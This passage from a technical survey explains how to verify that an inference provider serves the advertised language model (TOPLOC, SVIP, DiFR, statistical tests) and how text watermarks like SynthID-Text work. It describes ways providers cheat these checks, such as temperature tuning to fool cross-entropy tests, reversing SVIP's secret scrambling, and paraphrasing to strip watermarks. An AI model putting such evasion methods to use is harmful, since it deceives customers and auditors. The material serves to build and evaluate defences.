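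Validators can check only a sample of the attempts, as long as contributors cannot predict which ones. If validators replay a random 5% and always recognize a fake, someone who submits 100 fakes has a 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, chance of going undetected.

Jaghouar and colleagues added several checks for cheating that TOPLOC cannot detect:

- **Choice of problems.** A formula based on the contributor's address and the training step determines which problems to attempt, so nobody can pick only the easy ones.
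- **Early stopping.** An attempt must either reach the maximum length or finish with the model's end marker, and the model must have given that marker a probability above 10%.
- **Text from a smaller model.** The validator looks at the probability that the right model gives to each token. In honest text, most of these probabilities are close to 1. Text from a smaller model has a second cluster close to 0.

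The last two checks are rough. Even without any cheating, a model that samples at random will sometimes end an answer with a marker that had a low probability, and a small model that closely resembles the large one may not produce a clear second cluster.

One of TOPLOC's stated limits also affects reinforcement learning. The trainer keeps sending out new weights, and contributors use SHA-256 to check that they downloaded them correctly, but this doesn't prove that they used them. TOPLOC may miss a contributor who keeps using the previous version, because it differs from the current one by only a small amount of training.

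*Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) describes a related fingerprint, grail Proof, that is meant to rule out old versions of a model. For each token, it takes 32 last-layer values, rounds them on a logarithmic scale and condenses them into four bytes, about half as much as TOPLOC uses. Like TOPLOC, it allows for differences between machines, so it can detect an old version only if later training changed the activations by more than a change of hardware does.

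Prime Intellect used a second version of TOPLOC in June and July 2025 to produce SYNTHETIC-2, a collection of four million worked solutions for training other models. One of the models that generated them, DeepSeek-R1, was too large for most contributors' machines, so each machine in a group ran only some of its layers and passed the activations on to the next. According to Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2* (2025), the validator first checks the group's final result. If that fails, the validator replays the layers one machine at a time, finds the first machine that went wrong and withholds its reward. The new version also fixes the sampler's random numbers so that a validator can check the choice of tokens. The company acknowledges that the original version did not allow this check.

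Contributors to SYNTHETIC-2 supplied 1,253 GPUs, from gaming cards to data-centre hardware. Prime Intellect's *SYNTHETIC-2 Release* (2025) reports a false positive rate of 0.000925%, which is 37 penalties divided by four million samples. If the validators checked every sample, this is the best available evidence that TOPLOC rarely flags honest contributors, even on very mixed hardware. The true rate is higher if they checked only some. The calculation also counts all 37 penalties as mistakes, and it doesn't measure how many cheats went undetected.

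The median check used 25 times fewer computing resources than repeating the original run. This is a much larger reduction than the factor of three to five that Karvonen and colleagues give for replay, presumably because spreading a model across distant machines makes the original run slow and wasteful. Prime Intellect's later work may rely less on such checks. The infrastructure chapter of *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on its next large model, has no section on TOPLOC.

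### SVIP: a small trained network and a secret

A TOPLOC verifier needs the full model and a GPU that can run it. This suits a company like Prime Intellect, but most customers have neither. *SVIP* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2024) proposes a check that customers can run on an ordinary computer with the help of a trusted platform, such as the marketplace where they found the provider.

The initial approach used a classifier, trained on 90,000 prompts, to distinguish Llama-2-13B from six smaller models by their text alone. It wrongly flagged 36% of Llama-2-13B's answers and accepted 59% of the smaller models' answers, so the next approach used activations.

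The platform trains a set of small networks for each model it wants to check. The first condenses the model's last-layer activations for a prompt into 1,024 numbers. The second uses these to predict a target, a list of 128 numbers that a third network computes from the prompt's text. The first two networks are trained only on the genuine model's activations, so they predict the target poorly when the activations come from another model.

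For each request, the provider runs the model and the first network and returns the 1,024 numbers, about 4 kilobytes, with the answer. The customer computes the prediction and the target and accepts the answer if the two are close enough. Since the target depends on the prompt, the provider can't reuse activations from an earlier request.

If the target depended only on the prompt, a provider could compute it and search for 1,024 numbers that lead to it, without running any language model. This attack succeeded 99.9% of the time. SVIP therefore makes the target also depend on a 48-bit secret. The customer receives the secret, and the provider receives only a scrambled form of it that the first network needs.

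Sun and colleagues tested SVIP on five models with 13 to 70 billion parameters. It wrongly flagged 3.0 to 4.4% of honest answers and failed to flag at most 2.4% of answers from six smaller models. Sun and colleagues call the first kind of error a false negative and the second a false positive, the reverse of the usage here. The customer's part of the check took under 0.01 seconds, whereas a cryptographic proof of the same kind of run took the provider over 13 minutes.

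Honest answers fail too often for the customer to rely on a single result, so the customer has to combine many. With error rates below 5%, 30 answers are enough to reduce the risk of either mistake to less than 1 in 100,000, provided that the dishonest provider always uses the wrong model. If it cheats on only a tenth of the requests, the customer needs far more answers to distinguish it reliably from an honest provider. At the error rates for Llama-3.1-70B, an honest provider would fail about one check in 30 on average, and this dishonest one about four.

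A provider who has seen enough requests under one secret can also train a small network that makes a cheaper model's activations look like the right ones. For Llama-2-13B, this attack worked less than half the time with up to 400 prompts, so the platform has to change the secret every few hundred requests. Another attack is to pose as a customer, collect secrets with their scrambled forms, and learn to reverse the scrambling. This attack recovered almost nothing with 10,000 pairs, but with 200,000 it recovered 12 to 40% of new secrets, depending on the model.

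Sun and colleagues suggest retraining the networks after 200,000 secrets, or roughly 80 to 120 million requests. This seems late, since an attacker who knows even 12% of the secrets can cheat freely on requests that use them. Retraining takes less than an hour and a half on one GPU, so a platform could do it much more often.

SVIP's main tests are also easier than TOPLOC's hardest ones. The substitutes were models of at most 7 billion parameters, which differ far more from the advertised model than a quantized copy does. The 1,024 numbers depend only on the prompt, so a provider could run the advertised model over the prompt, return the correct numbers and let a cheaper model write the answer. Under TOPLOC, such a provider would at least have to run the advertised model over the answer too.

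## Comparing a run with a seeded replay: DiFR

A TOPLOC fingerprint shows that the advertised model can process a text, but not that the model wrote it. Karvonen and colleagues address this gap by checking the sampler. A verifier can repeat the sampler's random choices by using the same seed.

DiFR (Divergence-From-Reference) has two forms. Token-DiFR compares the tokens in an answer with those the verifier's own copy of the model would have picked. Activation-DiFR compares compressed activations, as TOPLOC does, and needs far fewer tokens than Token-DiFR but doesn't check the sampler.

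### How a seed settles the choice of tokens

The scores that the sampler works with are called logits. At temperature T, a token with logit ℓᵢ has the probability

pᵢ = exp(ℓᵢ/T) / Σ exp(ℓⱼ/T)

The usual sampler, which adds noise to the logits, uses the Gumbel-max method, named after the statistician Emil Gumbel. It first discards unlikely tokens. A top-k filter keeps the k highest logits, and a top-p filter keeps the smallest group of likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. For each remaining token, the sampler draws a random number u between 0 and 1, converts it into the noise

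g = −ln(−ln u)

and picks the token with the largest total ℓ + T · g. Nine out of ten noise values fall between about −1.1 and 3.

This formula selects each token with exactly its sampling probability. For each token, −ln u behaves like the waiting time for a clock that rings at random moments, once a minute on average. Adding the logit speeds up the clock by a factor of exp(ℓ/T), and the token whose clock rings first has the largest total. If one token is three times as probable as another, its clock runs three times as fast and is three times as likely to ring first.

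The seed determines all the noise values, so two honest parties using the same seed can disagree only when the largest totals are so close that rounding changes which one is largest. (If the noise also depends on a secret key, the choices can serve as a watermark in the text.) *MarginGate* (2026) similarly reports that at temperature zero, changes in batch size rarely changed a token, and when they did, the top logits were nearly tied. On Llama 3.1-8B, checking the 18.6% of steps with the smallest gaps between top logits was enough to make the output repeatable.

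Karvonen and colleagues measured how often the provider's token matched the verifier's:

| Provider's run | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, same set-up as the verifier | 99% | 99% | 100% |
| Honest, other hardware or software | 99% | 99% | 95–98% |
| Temperature 1.1 instead of 1.0 | 97% | 98% | 99% |
| Working memory stored in 8 bits | 97% | 97% | 96% |
| Weights stored in 4 bits | 92% | 92% | 93% |
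| Wrong seed | 76% | 79% | 85% |

Even with the wrong seed, about four in five tokens match, because one token often scores so far above the others that the noise doesn't change which one is chosen. These tokens provide little evidence either way, so a verifier needs a fairly long text.

### The Token-DiFR score

Simply counting mismatches would treat a near tie like a choice that the model would never have made. Token-DiFR instead measures how far the provider's token falls behind the verifier's. If t is the token in the answer and v is the one that the verifier's copy picks with the same seed, the score is

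δ = (ℓᵥ + T · gᵥ) − (ℓₜ + T · gₜ)

Suppose the text so far is "Tomorrow will be", the temperature is 1 and only three tokens are left after filtering:

| Token | Logit | Probability | Noise | Total | Score if the provider sent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 2.0 | 56% | −0.3 | 1.7 | 0.7 |
| cold | 1.5 | 34% | 0.9 | 2.4 | 0 |
| wet | 0.2 | 9% | 0.4 | 0.6 | 1.8 |

The verifier's copy picks "cold". An honest provider whose logits differ by a few hundredths also picks "cold" and scores 0. A provider running a quantized copy might compute logits of 2.6, 1.2 and 0.3, which give totals of 2.3, 2.1 and 0.7. It then sends "sunny" and scores 0.7. Without the seed, "sunny" would look normal because it is the most likely of the three.

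Suppose the noise for "cold" had been 0.21. The totals for "sunny" and "cold" would be 1.70 and 1.71, so an honest provider's rounding could change the choice to "sunny", giving a score of only 0.01. In general, the score is the smallest error in the gap between the two logits that could explain the mismatch.

If the verifier's filters would have discarded the provider's token, the score is infinite. Karvonen and colleagues therefore cap the scores, for example at the 99.9th percentile of honest scores. A well-chosen cap can reduce the number of tokens needed by more than a factor of five. The verifier then averages the capped scores over a batch of tokens. For example, scores of 0, 0, 0.7 and 0 average 0.175. The verifier flags the batch if its average is above the limit set from honest runs.

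A provider can no longer pass the check by generating text with a small model and using the correct model only to process that text, because the small model's tokens would often differ from those the correct model would choose with the same seed. The provider could use the correct model to find and replace each token that fails the check, but the customer would then receive the same text that the correct model would have generated.

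The customer or a fixed rule should choose the seed. A provider that chooses the seed could generate many answers with different seeds and send the one it prefers, and every one of them would pass.

### Activation-DiFR: comparing compressed activations

When the tokens match, Token-DiFR learns nothing about how close the underlying numbers were. Activation-DiFR compares those numbers directly, in four steps:

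1. The provider and the verifier use a shared seed to generate the same random matrix P. It has k rows, for example 8, and one column for each entry in a token's list of activations (4,096 in Llama 3.1-8B).
2. While generating, the provider multiplies the activations a by the matrix and sends the k results, f = Pa.
3. The verifier replays the text, obtains its own activations b and computes Pb.
4. The verifier measures the distance between the two fingerprints, ‖Pa − Pb‖.

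This distance equals ‖P(a − b)‖, the length of the difference between the two runs after the matrix compresses it. If that difference is the list (3, 4), its length is 5. Its projection has length 3 on the horizontal, 4 on the vertical and 5 on the list's own direction. The square of the projection, averaged over all directions, is 12.5, half of 5², because the squared projections onto any two perpendicular directions add up to 5².

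In 4,096 dimensions, projecting a vector onto eight random perpendicular directions keeps on average 8/4,096, or 1/512, of its squared length. Multiplying the squared fingerprint distance by 512 therefore estimates the true squared distance. For a single token, this estimate is typically off by about half with eight directions and by about a quarter with 32. Averaging over several tokens makes it more accurate. The Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma of 1984 shows that the number of directions needed to preserve all the distances among n points to within a chosen percentage grows only with the logarithm of n, however long the original lists are.

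An Activation-DiFR fingerprint is a keyed, compressed copy of the activations. It isn't a cryptographic hash, because similar activations get similar fingerprints by design, and anyone who knows P can find very different activations with the same fingerprint by adding any list of numbers that P turns into zeros. The provider needs P to compute the fingerprint, so the key isn't secret from the party most likely to cheat. A dishonest provider might train a network that takes little compute to run to predict the k numbers directly, and the DiFR experiments don't cover this attack.

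Like TOPLOC, Activation-DiFR can't show whether the model wrote the text. Karvonen and colleagues recommend combining it with Token-DiFR where a mistake would have serious consequences.

### How many tokens a verifier needs

The experiments used Llama 3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B and the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. Each model answered 2,000 UltraChat prompts in nine configurations, with up to 512 tokens per answer. The reference configuration ran on an Nvidia H200 GPU. Four honest variants changed the type of GPU, split the model across four GPUs or used different serving software. The other four configurations each had a fault: 4-bit weights, an 8-bit KV cache (which stores results for earlier tokens), a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0, or the wrong seed.

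Karvonen and colleagues report about a million output tokens per configuration, although their tables list 0.4 to 0.8 million. The verifier replayed the text with the reference configuration.

Qwen3-30B-A3B was the hardest model to check. The table shows Token-DiFR's AUC on this model at a false positive rate of 1%. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance.

| Tokens in the batch | Wrong seed | 4-bit weights | 8-bit working memory | Temperature 1.1 |
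|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.998 | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| 300 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| 3,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The paper's main claim is that Token-DiFR detects 4-bit quantization with an AUC above 0.999 within 300 tokens. That figure covers all false positive rates. At the strict rate, the AUC for 300 tokens is 0.98, and a verifier who wants near certainty should use closer to 1,000. The batches consist of tokens drawn at random from many answers, so a single 300-token answer could provide less evidence, for example if it is a list of consecutive numbers in which every token is easy to predict.

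Activation-DiFR detected 4-bit weights from two tokens, with an AUC of 0.9997 overall and 0.985 at the strict rate. With four tokens, both figures were 1. Detecting the 8-bit working memory took about 16 tokens. A verifier can therefore check individual answers with Activation-DiFR, but often has to pool several with Token-DiFR. If only one answer in 20 comes from the wrong model, pooling all 20 dilutes the evidence.

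Activation-DiFR's results on wrong seeds show why the strict rate matters. It appeared to detect them with an overall AUC of about 0.85, even though the seed has no effect on a model's activations for a given text. The faulty runs all used the same type of GPU while the honest ones used several, so the classifier had probably learned to recognize the hardware. At the strict rate, its AUC was 0.51.

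Activation-DiFR also needs less data than TOPLOC to reach the same accuracy. In the hardest setting, the provider used an A100, the verifier used an H200, and the fault was 8-bit working memory on Qwen3-30B-A3B. To reach an AUC of 0.999 at the strict rate, Activation-DiFR needed 7.25 bytes per token and TOPLOC needed 32. With matching hardware, the figures fell to about 0.3 and 0.6 bytes. Token-DiFR needs no extra data apart from the seed.

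### Noisy models and small faults

Token-DiFR worked well on the two smaller models even when the verifier's hardware differed from the provider's. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, some honest runs scored worse than dishonest ones. An honest run with Hugging Face's software averaged 0.06, compared with 0.05 for the model with 4-bit weights.

Karvonen and colleagues left the Hugging Face runs out of their main results for this model because they judged the differences too large to count as harmless noise. They argue that users should decide which differences they accept. This is reasonable if the provider and its customers agree on the software in advance. Without that agreement, a verifier could accuse an honest provider of quantizing the model.

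The temperature change went undetected because raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.1 makes the noise only 10% larger. In the weather example, the totals become 1.67, 2.49 and 0.64, and "cold" still wins. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, 99% of the tokens still matched the verifier's, a higher share than in an honest run on an A100.

Karvonen and colleagues also simulated a sampler bug, partly in response to an incident at Anthropic. A bug there went unnoticed for weeks and stopped the sampler from picking the most likely tokens, so some answers to English prompts contained Thai or Chinese characters. In the simulation, the sampler ignored the model's probabilities 1% of the time and picked at random from the 2 or 32 most likely tokens. Token-DiFR missed the two-token version on Qwen3-30B-A3B.

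Two changes can make small faults easier to detect. The first is for the verifier to use the same GPU type, division of work and software as the provider. With that match, Token-DiFR detected even the smallest faults within a few thousand tokens. The second is to combine the scores differently, because a few very bad tokens barely affect a plain average over thousands of good ones. Setting all but the most extreme scores to zero before averaging raised the AUC for the two-token bug to 1.0 with 10,000 tokens.

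Karvonen and colleagues don't report the second remedy's results for the temperature change, but their tables suggest it could help. At a temperature of 1.1, the verifier's filters would have discarded 0.40% of the provider's tokens, or about 40 in a batch of 10,000. In honest runs with the same software, they would have discarded at most 0.12%, or about 12 in a batch of that size.

Exactly repeatable inference would make these statistics unnecessary. One way to achieve it is to process each request separately, but according to *LLM-42*, this makes a server much slower. Another is to use kernels that give the same result for any batch size, but these require new code and slow down every request, including those that nobody will check. They also don't remove the differences between types of GPU.

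Some attackers publish weights that behave normally at full precision but maliciously once a user quantizes them. *Detecting 4-Bit Adversaries at the Token Level* tested whether Token-DiFR can detect such weights on three small models. Token-DiFR also flagged clean 4-bit copies, because the test compared both clean and malicious copies with a full-precision model. Comparing them with a clean 4-bit model removed the false alarms, and Token-DiFR still flagged every malicious copy. A verifier therefore has to replay the version the provider claims to serve, at the same precision.

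### Fooling a test that ignores the seed

A verifier without the seed can still measure how unlikely an answer is under the right model. The usual measure is cross-entropy, the average of −ln p over the answer's tokens, where p is the probability that the model gave to each token. A quantized model's choices are slightly less likely under the original model. On Llama 3.1-8B, 4-bit weights raised the cross-entropy from 0.50 to 0.56.

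A provider can hide this increase by lowering the temperature, which makes the quantized model pick likely tokens more often. Karvonen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.89 for the 4-bit weights and 0.96 for the 8-bit working memory. The cross-entropy test then did little better than chance. Token-DiFR still detected both faults, because lowering the temperature doesn't bring the model's token choices closer to the seeded ones. For the 4-bit weights, Token-DiFR's average score rose slightly, from 0.04 to 0.05.

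For the 4-bit weights, the tuning brought the average cross-entropy down to 0.46, below its target of 0.50. The test flagged only unusually high values, so a test that also flagged low values might have caught this run. A provider could avoid being caught this way by tuning the temperature more finely.

Cross-entropy is still a useful fallback when a provider won't share seeds. It needs about five to ten times as many tokens as Token-DiFR to detect quantization, but it detected the temperature change that Token-DiFR missed on Qwen3-30B-A3B. Cross-entropy also varies with the content of the answer. Counting from 1 to 100 gives a lower value than listing random numbers, even if the right model wrote both.

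### Checking public providers at temperature zero

At temperature zero, the sampler adds no noise, so the verifier needs no seed or help from the provider. Karvonen and colleagues used this method to check five companies that served Llama 3.1-8B in November 2025. They sent each company the same 2,000 prompts and collected about 500,000 tokens from each. For comparison, they ran the model themselves in bf16, with 8-bit weights, with 8-bit working memory, and with 4-bit weights.

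Groq's score fell between those of the bf16 model and the one with 8-bit working memory, which fits its advertised precision. Silicon Flow advertises 8-bit weights, and its score was close to that of the model with 8-bit weights. Hyperbolic, Cerebras and DeepInfra differed more from the bf16 model. Cerebras and DeepInfra used an older conversation template with an older system prompt, which probably explains much of their difference. A high score shows that something differs from the verifier's set-up, but finding the cause takes further work.

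A dishonest provider could also use the right model only for requests at temperature zero. Most customers use higher temperatures, so checking their answers requires seeds.

### What the provider has to share

To check ordinary requests, the verifier needs the model's weights, the seed and the exact sampling procedure, so outsiders can check only open models. A company with a secret model can still use the method to find bugs in its own service. vLLM, a widely used open-source serving program, already accepts a seed with each request, and its sampling code is public. Karvonen and colleagues point out that a verifier can check any past request if the provider keeps its seeds and logs.

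Other samplers need different scores. Hugging Face's software lays the tokens' probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draws one random number and picks the token whose interval contains it. For this sampler, the verifier can measure how close the random number is to the interval of the token in the answer. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for cryptographic proofs of inference, uses Gumbel noise but draws one value for each group of tokens.

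Speculative decoding is harder to check. To save time, a small draft model proposes several tokens and the large model accepts or replaces them. The provider would have to record how the system chose each token, and the verifier would have to run both models. Karvonen and colleagues outline such a check but do not test it.

Verification is cheap because most faults affect every answer, so a small random sample is enough. At a few dollars per million tokens, replaying a batch of 10,000 tokens costs a few cents.

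### Statistical tests without a seed

Several tests need only the text of the answers. They ask whether the provider's answers look like a sample from the right model. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, collect about ten answers to each of 25 prompts from the provider and the same number from a trusted copy. They measure the similarity of two answers by counting the positions at which both have the same token. The test then computes

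similarity within the provider's answers + similarity within the trusted answers − 2 × similarity between the two groups

Suppose answers within each group agree on an average of 30 out of 50 positions, while answers from different groups agree on an average of 27. The result is 30 + 30 − 2 × 27 = 6. If both groups came from the same model, the result would be close to zero. To judge whether 6 is unusually high, the tester can shuffle the answers between the groups many times and recompute the result each time.

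In simulations, the median detection rate for quantized and watermarked models was 77.4%. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 services that offered Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per service, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's published weights. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) applied the test to unofficial resellers of well-known models and flagged one reseller's versions of GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5 on mathematics and science questions. According to the study, a pass does not guarantee that a reseller is serving the model it claims to, because the test covers only the sampled answers.

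*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that needs only one answer per prompt from the provider, so the audit can look like ordinary traffic. For each prompt, the tester generates 100 answers with a trusted copy of the model. The tester scores each answer, including the provider's, by how far down the trusted model's list of likely tokens its tokens come, then finds where the provider's answer ranks among the 100. If it scores higher than 83 of them, its rank is 0.83. If the provider is running the right model, the ranks over many prompts should be spread evenly between 0 and 1. A model that picks unlikely tokens too often has too many ranks near 1.

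Zhu and colleagues used 100 prompts per test and varied the share of answers that came from a quantized model. Averaged over all shares, the rank test detected 4-bit versions of three models 39 to 64% of the time. It detected 8-bit versions 5 to 13% of the time, with a false positive rate of 5%. Token-DiFR detected 8-bit working memory and weights with a few thousand tokens, about as much text as these 100 short answers contain. It also needs one parallel pass per answer, while the rank test generates 10,000 answers for comparison.

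The rank test has an advantage over the similarity test when the formatting differs. One provider of Mistral-7B left out the space at the start of each answer, which shifted the text. The similarity test flagged this provider every time, while the rank test flagged it 19% of the time. With the space restored, the similarity test flagged it 21% of the time.

Text-only tests have more trouble with a provider that cheats occasionally. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) describes providers that mix answers from two models at random, or recognize benchmark questions and answer those honestly. Honest providers vary too, since they choose their own temperatures, default system prompts and penalties for repeated words. A test strict enough to catch occasional cheating may also flag honest providers for these choices.

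Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, try to separate the two. Changes in settings shift all the answers a little, while a substitute model produces a few that are very unusual. The test first finds the temperature that best fits the whole batch. It then computes a score for each answer:

z = (actual surprise − expected surprise) / standard deviation

If the expected total surprise under the right model is 40, with a standard deviation of 3, an answer with a total surprise of 52 has a z of 4. The test counts the answers with z above 3 and raises an alarm if there are more than honest settings would produce. The limit was between five and eight out of 200 answers.

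On 26 honest services, the false positive rate never exceeded 6.9%. When 10% of 200 answers came from a substitute, the test detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. In comparisons on short answers, the similarity and rank tests detected none of these mixtures when Mei and colleagues adjusted them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. But their own test almost never detected an older release of the same model in long answers from its developer's platform. It also treats lower precision as honest variation, so three services with 4-bit versions of one model passed nearly every time.

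All three tests usually require a trusted copy of the model, which rules out most closed models unless the developer's own service can act as the reference. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) uses the developer's service this way. The auditor collects very short answers from the developer's service and the reseller, then compares how often each answer occurs, using at most a few hundred tokens per audit. The most capable opponent the paper considers is a provider that imitates the right model's answers to any such question, much as GhostPrint does with longer replies.

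## Keyed hashes in the choice of each token: text watermarks

A text watermark is a pattern in the wording itself, so it remains when someone pastes a paragraph into an email. The provider uses a secret key to steer the sampler's choices slightly, and anyone who holds the key can later find the pattern in the text alone, without the model or the prompt. DiFR and the statistical tests need a provider's seeds or a trusted copy of its model, so they don't help when nobody recorded where the text came from.

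### Green and red tokens

Much later work builds on a method that Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023) introduced in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. For each new token, the sampler takes four steps:

1. It hashes the preceding token together with the secret key.
2. It uses the hash to seed a random number generator, which colours a share γ of the vocabulary green and the rest red.
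3. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
4. It samples from the new probabilities as usual.

In the earlier weather example, "sunny" had a probability of 56%, "cold" 34% and "wet" 9%. If only "cold" is green and δ is 2, its probability rises to 79%. The colours depend on the preceding word, so the text as a whole doesn't favour any particular word. A stricter version of the method bans red tokens, but then the model can't write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" is red.

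To test a text, the detector recomputes the colour of every token and counts the green ones. It then calculates

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

where G is the number of green tokens and T is the total. An unmarked text has about γT green tokens by chance, so the top of the fraction is the surplus. The bottom is the standard deviation of that count in unmarked text. Suppose a quarter of the vocabulary is green and a 200-token text has 90 green tokens. Chance would give 50, with a standard deviation of √37.5, or about 6.1, so z is 40/6.1, or about 6.5.

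On a normal curve, a z this high occurs in about 1 in 30 billion unmarked texts. The curve is an approximation, and the exact binomial probability is about 1 in 1.5 billion. *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) colours each token independently so that it can use the exact test. The difference hardly matters for a z of 6.5, but *A Resilient and Accessible Distribution-Preserving Watermark for Large Language Models* (2023) found that the z-test flagged unmarked texts more often than the theory predicts. Repetition can also cause false alarms. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", an article that uses the name 20 times gets 20 green tokens from one chance colouring. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore recommend counting each repeated pair only once.

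"A Watermark for Large Language Models" suggests a threshold of z > 4, which has a theoretical false positive rate of 3 in 100,000. With half the vocabulary green and δ at 2, this threshold caught 98.4% of watermarked 200-token texts from a small model, OPT-1.3B, and flagged none of about 500 human texts.

### SynthID-Text: a tournament between tokens

Adding δ changes the model's probabilities, which can make the text slightly worse. Google's SynthID-Text has a setting that leaves the probabilities unchanged on average. *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) describes how it works. The sampler hashes the last four tokens with the key to get a seed, then uses the seed to give every token in the vocabulary 30 pseudorandom scores, each 0 or 1.

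The sampler then runs a knockout tournament. It draws candidate tokens from the model's ordinary probabilities and pairs them up. In each pair, the candidate with the higher first score wins, and ties are broken at random. The winners are paired again and compared on their second scores, and so on until one is left. Three rounds need only eight candidates, but thirty rounds would need more than a billion, so software can instead calculate how each round changes the probabilities.

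A single round with two possible tokens shows why the probabilities stay the same on average. Suppose "sunny" has a probability of 60% and "cold" 40%. If only "cold" has a score of 1, it wins unless both draws are "sunny". Both draws are "sunny" 36% of the time, so "cold" wins the other 64%.

| Score of "sunny" | Score of "cold" | Chance that "cold" wins |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40% |
| 1 | 1 | 40% |
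| 0 | 1 | 64% |
| 1 | 0 | 16% |

The four cases are equally likely, and their average is 40%. The Gumbel sampler has the same property when its noise comes from a secret key. With a fixed key, though, repeated answers to one prompt become more alike. If the same four tokens recur within an answer, SynthID-Text samples the next token without the watermark, because biasing the choice the same way twice could make the model repeat itself.

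The detector averages the scores of all the tokens. In unmarked text the average should be 0.5. A 200-token text has 6,000 scores, so the standard deviation of the average is about 0.0065, and an average of 0.53 gives a z-score of about 4.6. *TextSeal* (2026) uses a test of this kind instead of SynthID-Text's detector, which is trained on a particular collection of texts.

Dathathri and colleagues compared about 20 million marked and unmarked answers from Gemini, Google's chatbot. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates differed by at most 0.02%, which was not statistically significant. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the tournament added 0.57% to the time per token.

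Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024. Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Act has required providers to make AI-generated content detectable by machine. The European Commission (2026) published a voluntary Code of Practice for this in June, and *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organizations signed it. Anthropic also signed, and its article *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) describes Claude's watermark as a version of SynthID-Text. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists 19 Claude models that carry it.

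### Why predictable text carries little mark

A watermark has little effect when the model is nearly certain of the next token. Suppose a model gives "Lima" a probability of 99.9% as the capital of Peru. Even if "Lima" is red, every other token is green and δ is 2, the model still writes "Lima" 99.3% of the time. SynthID-Text has the same limit, because nearly all the candidates in its tournament are "Lima". In the 2023 tests, the marked texts that escaped detection were mostly passages that the model had memorized or that followed a rigid template, such as a list of dates and times.

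Nemecek and colleagues tested the public version of SynthID-Text on two chat models. They used 500 open-ended questions and 364 programming problems, and set the detector to a false positive rate of 1%.

| Result | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Marked prose detected at 200 tokens | 39% | 39% |
| Marked prose detected at 400 tokens | 59% | 56% |
| AUC for full-length prose | 0.78 | 0.82 |
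| AUC for full-length code | 0.55 | 0.57 |
| Programs that worked, with the mark | 61.8% | 60.7% |
| Programs that worked, without the mark | 61.4% | 63.8% |

In these tests, watermarking lowered coding performance by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. When Anthropic announced its watermark, many users objected that it would damage code. The bigger problem is that the detector barely works on code. Between 25 and 31% of the programs were identical with and without the watermark, and most were short.

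The detection rates for prose are also far below the 98.4% from 2023. In that test, OPT-1.3B continued news articles, where many next words are plausible, and its mark distorted the probabilities. Training a model to be a helpful chatbot tends to make it more certain of its next word, so the newer figures are probably a better guide to chatbots. They may still be somewhat low, because Nemecek and colleagues used a plain average of the scores instead of a trained detector. They also don't measure how well the mark works in Claude or Gemini, whose settings are secret.

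### How many preceding tokens to hash

The number of hashed tokens, h, is a compromise between surviving edits and resisting forgery. A token keeps its colour only if it and the h tokens before it are unchanged. If an editor replaces 30% of the tokens at random, the share that keep their colour is

0.7ʰ⁺¹

This is 49% for h = 1 and 17% for h = 4. In the worked example, the surplus of 40 green tokens shrinks to about 20 with h = 1 (z = 3.2) and to about 7 with h = 4 (z = 1.1). *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI* (2025) likewise found that hashing fewer tokens made the mark more robust in tests that replaced 30% of the tokens.

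But a small h makes the colours easier to learn. With h = 1, anyone can collect a lot of marked text and count which words follow "the" more often than in unmarked text. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion pairs, but a forger only needs the common ones. With h = 4, there are about 3 × 10²³ sequences of five tokens, and most never appear twice. Some schemes hash no preceding tokens and use one fixed green list throughout. This survives edits best but is the easiest to work out.

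Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest hashing two or three tokens. They also describe a variant in which the hash selects one token to use from a longer window of the last h tokens. Changing one token in the window then disturbs a later colour with a probability of only 1/h. The colour also depends on the candidate token, which hides the rule further.

### Removing the mark by rewriting

A paraphrase usually keeps some of the original names and phrases, and the tokens in these can keep their colours. Paraphrasing therefore mainly increases the amount of text the detector needs. In the worked example, 45% of the tokens are green, and z reaches 4 after 75 tokens. If a paraphrase lowers the green share to 30%, z reaches 4 after 1,200 tokens.

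Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*, had GPT-3.5 and a specialized model paraphrase watermarked texts. The detector's AUC stayed above 0.85 for texts of 200 tokens and above 0.9 for texts of 600. Volunteers who tried to remove the watermark by hand weakened it more, but the detector still usually found it after about 800 tokens, at a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000.

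Newer studies found weaker detection after paraphrasing. *VOW* (2026) also used GPT-3.5 to paraphrase text with red-green marks and measured lower AUCs than earlier research reported. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a green-list mark for mixture-of-experts models. After a 7-billion-parameter model paraphrased the marked texts, largely keeping their meaning, the detector caught 34.9% of those from one model and 57.0% of those from another. This mark also depends on which sub-networks process each token, so it may be more fragile than an ordinary green-list mark.

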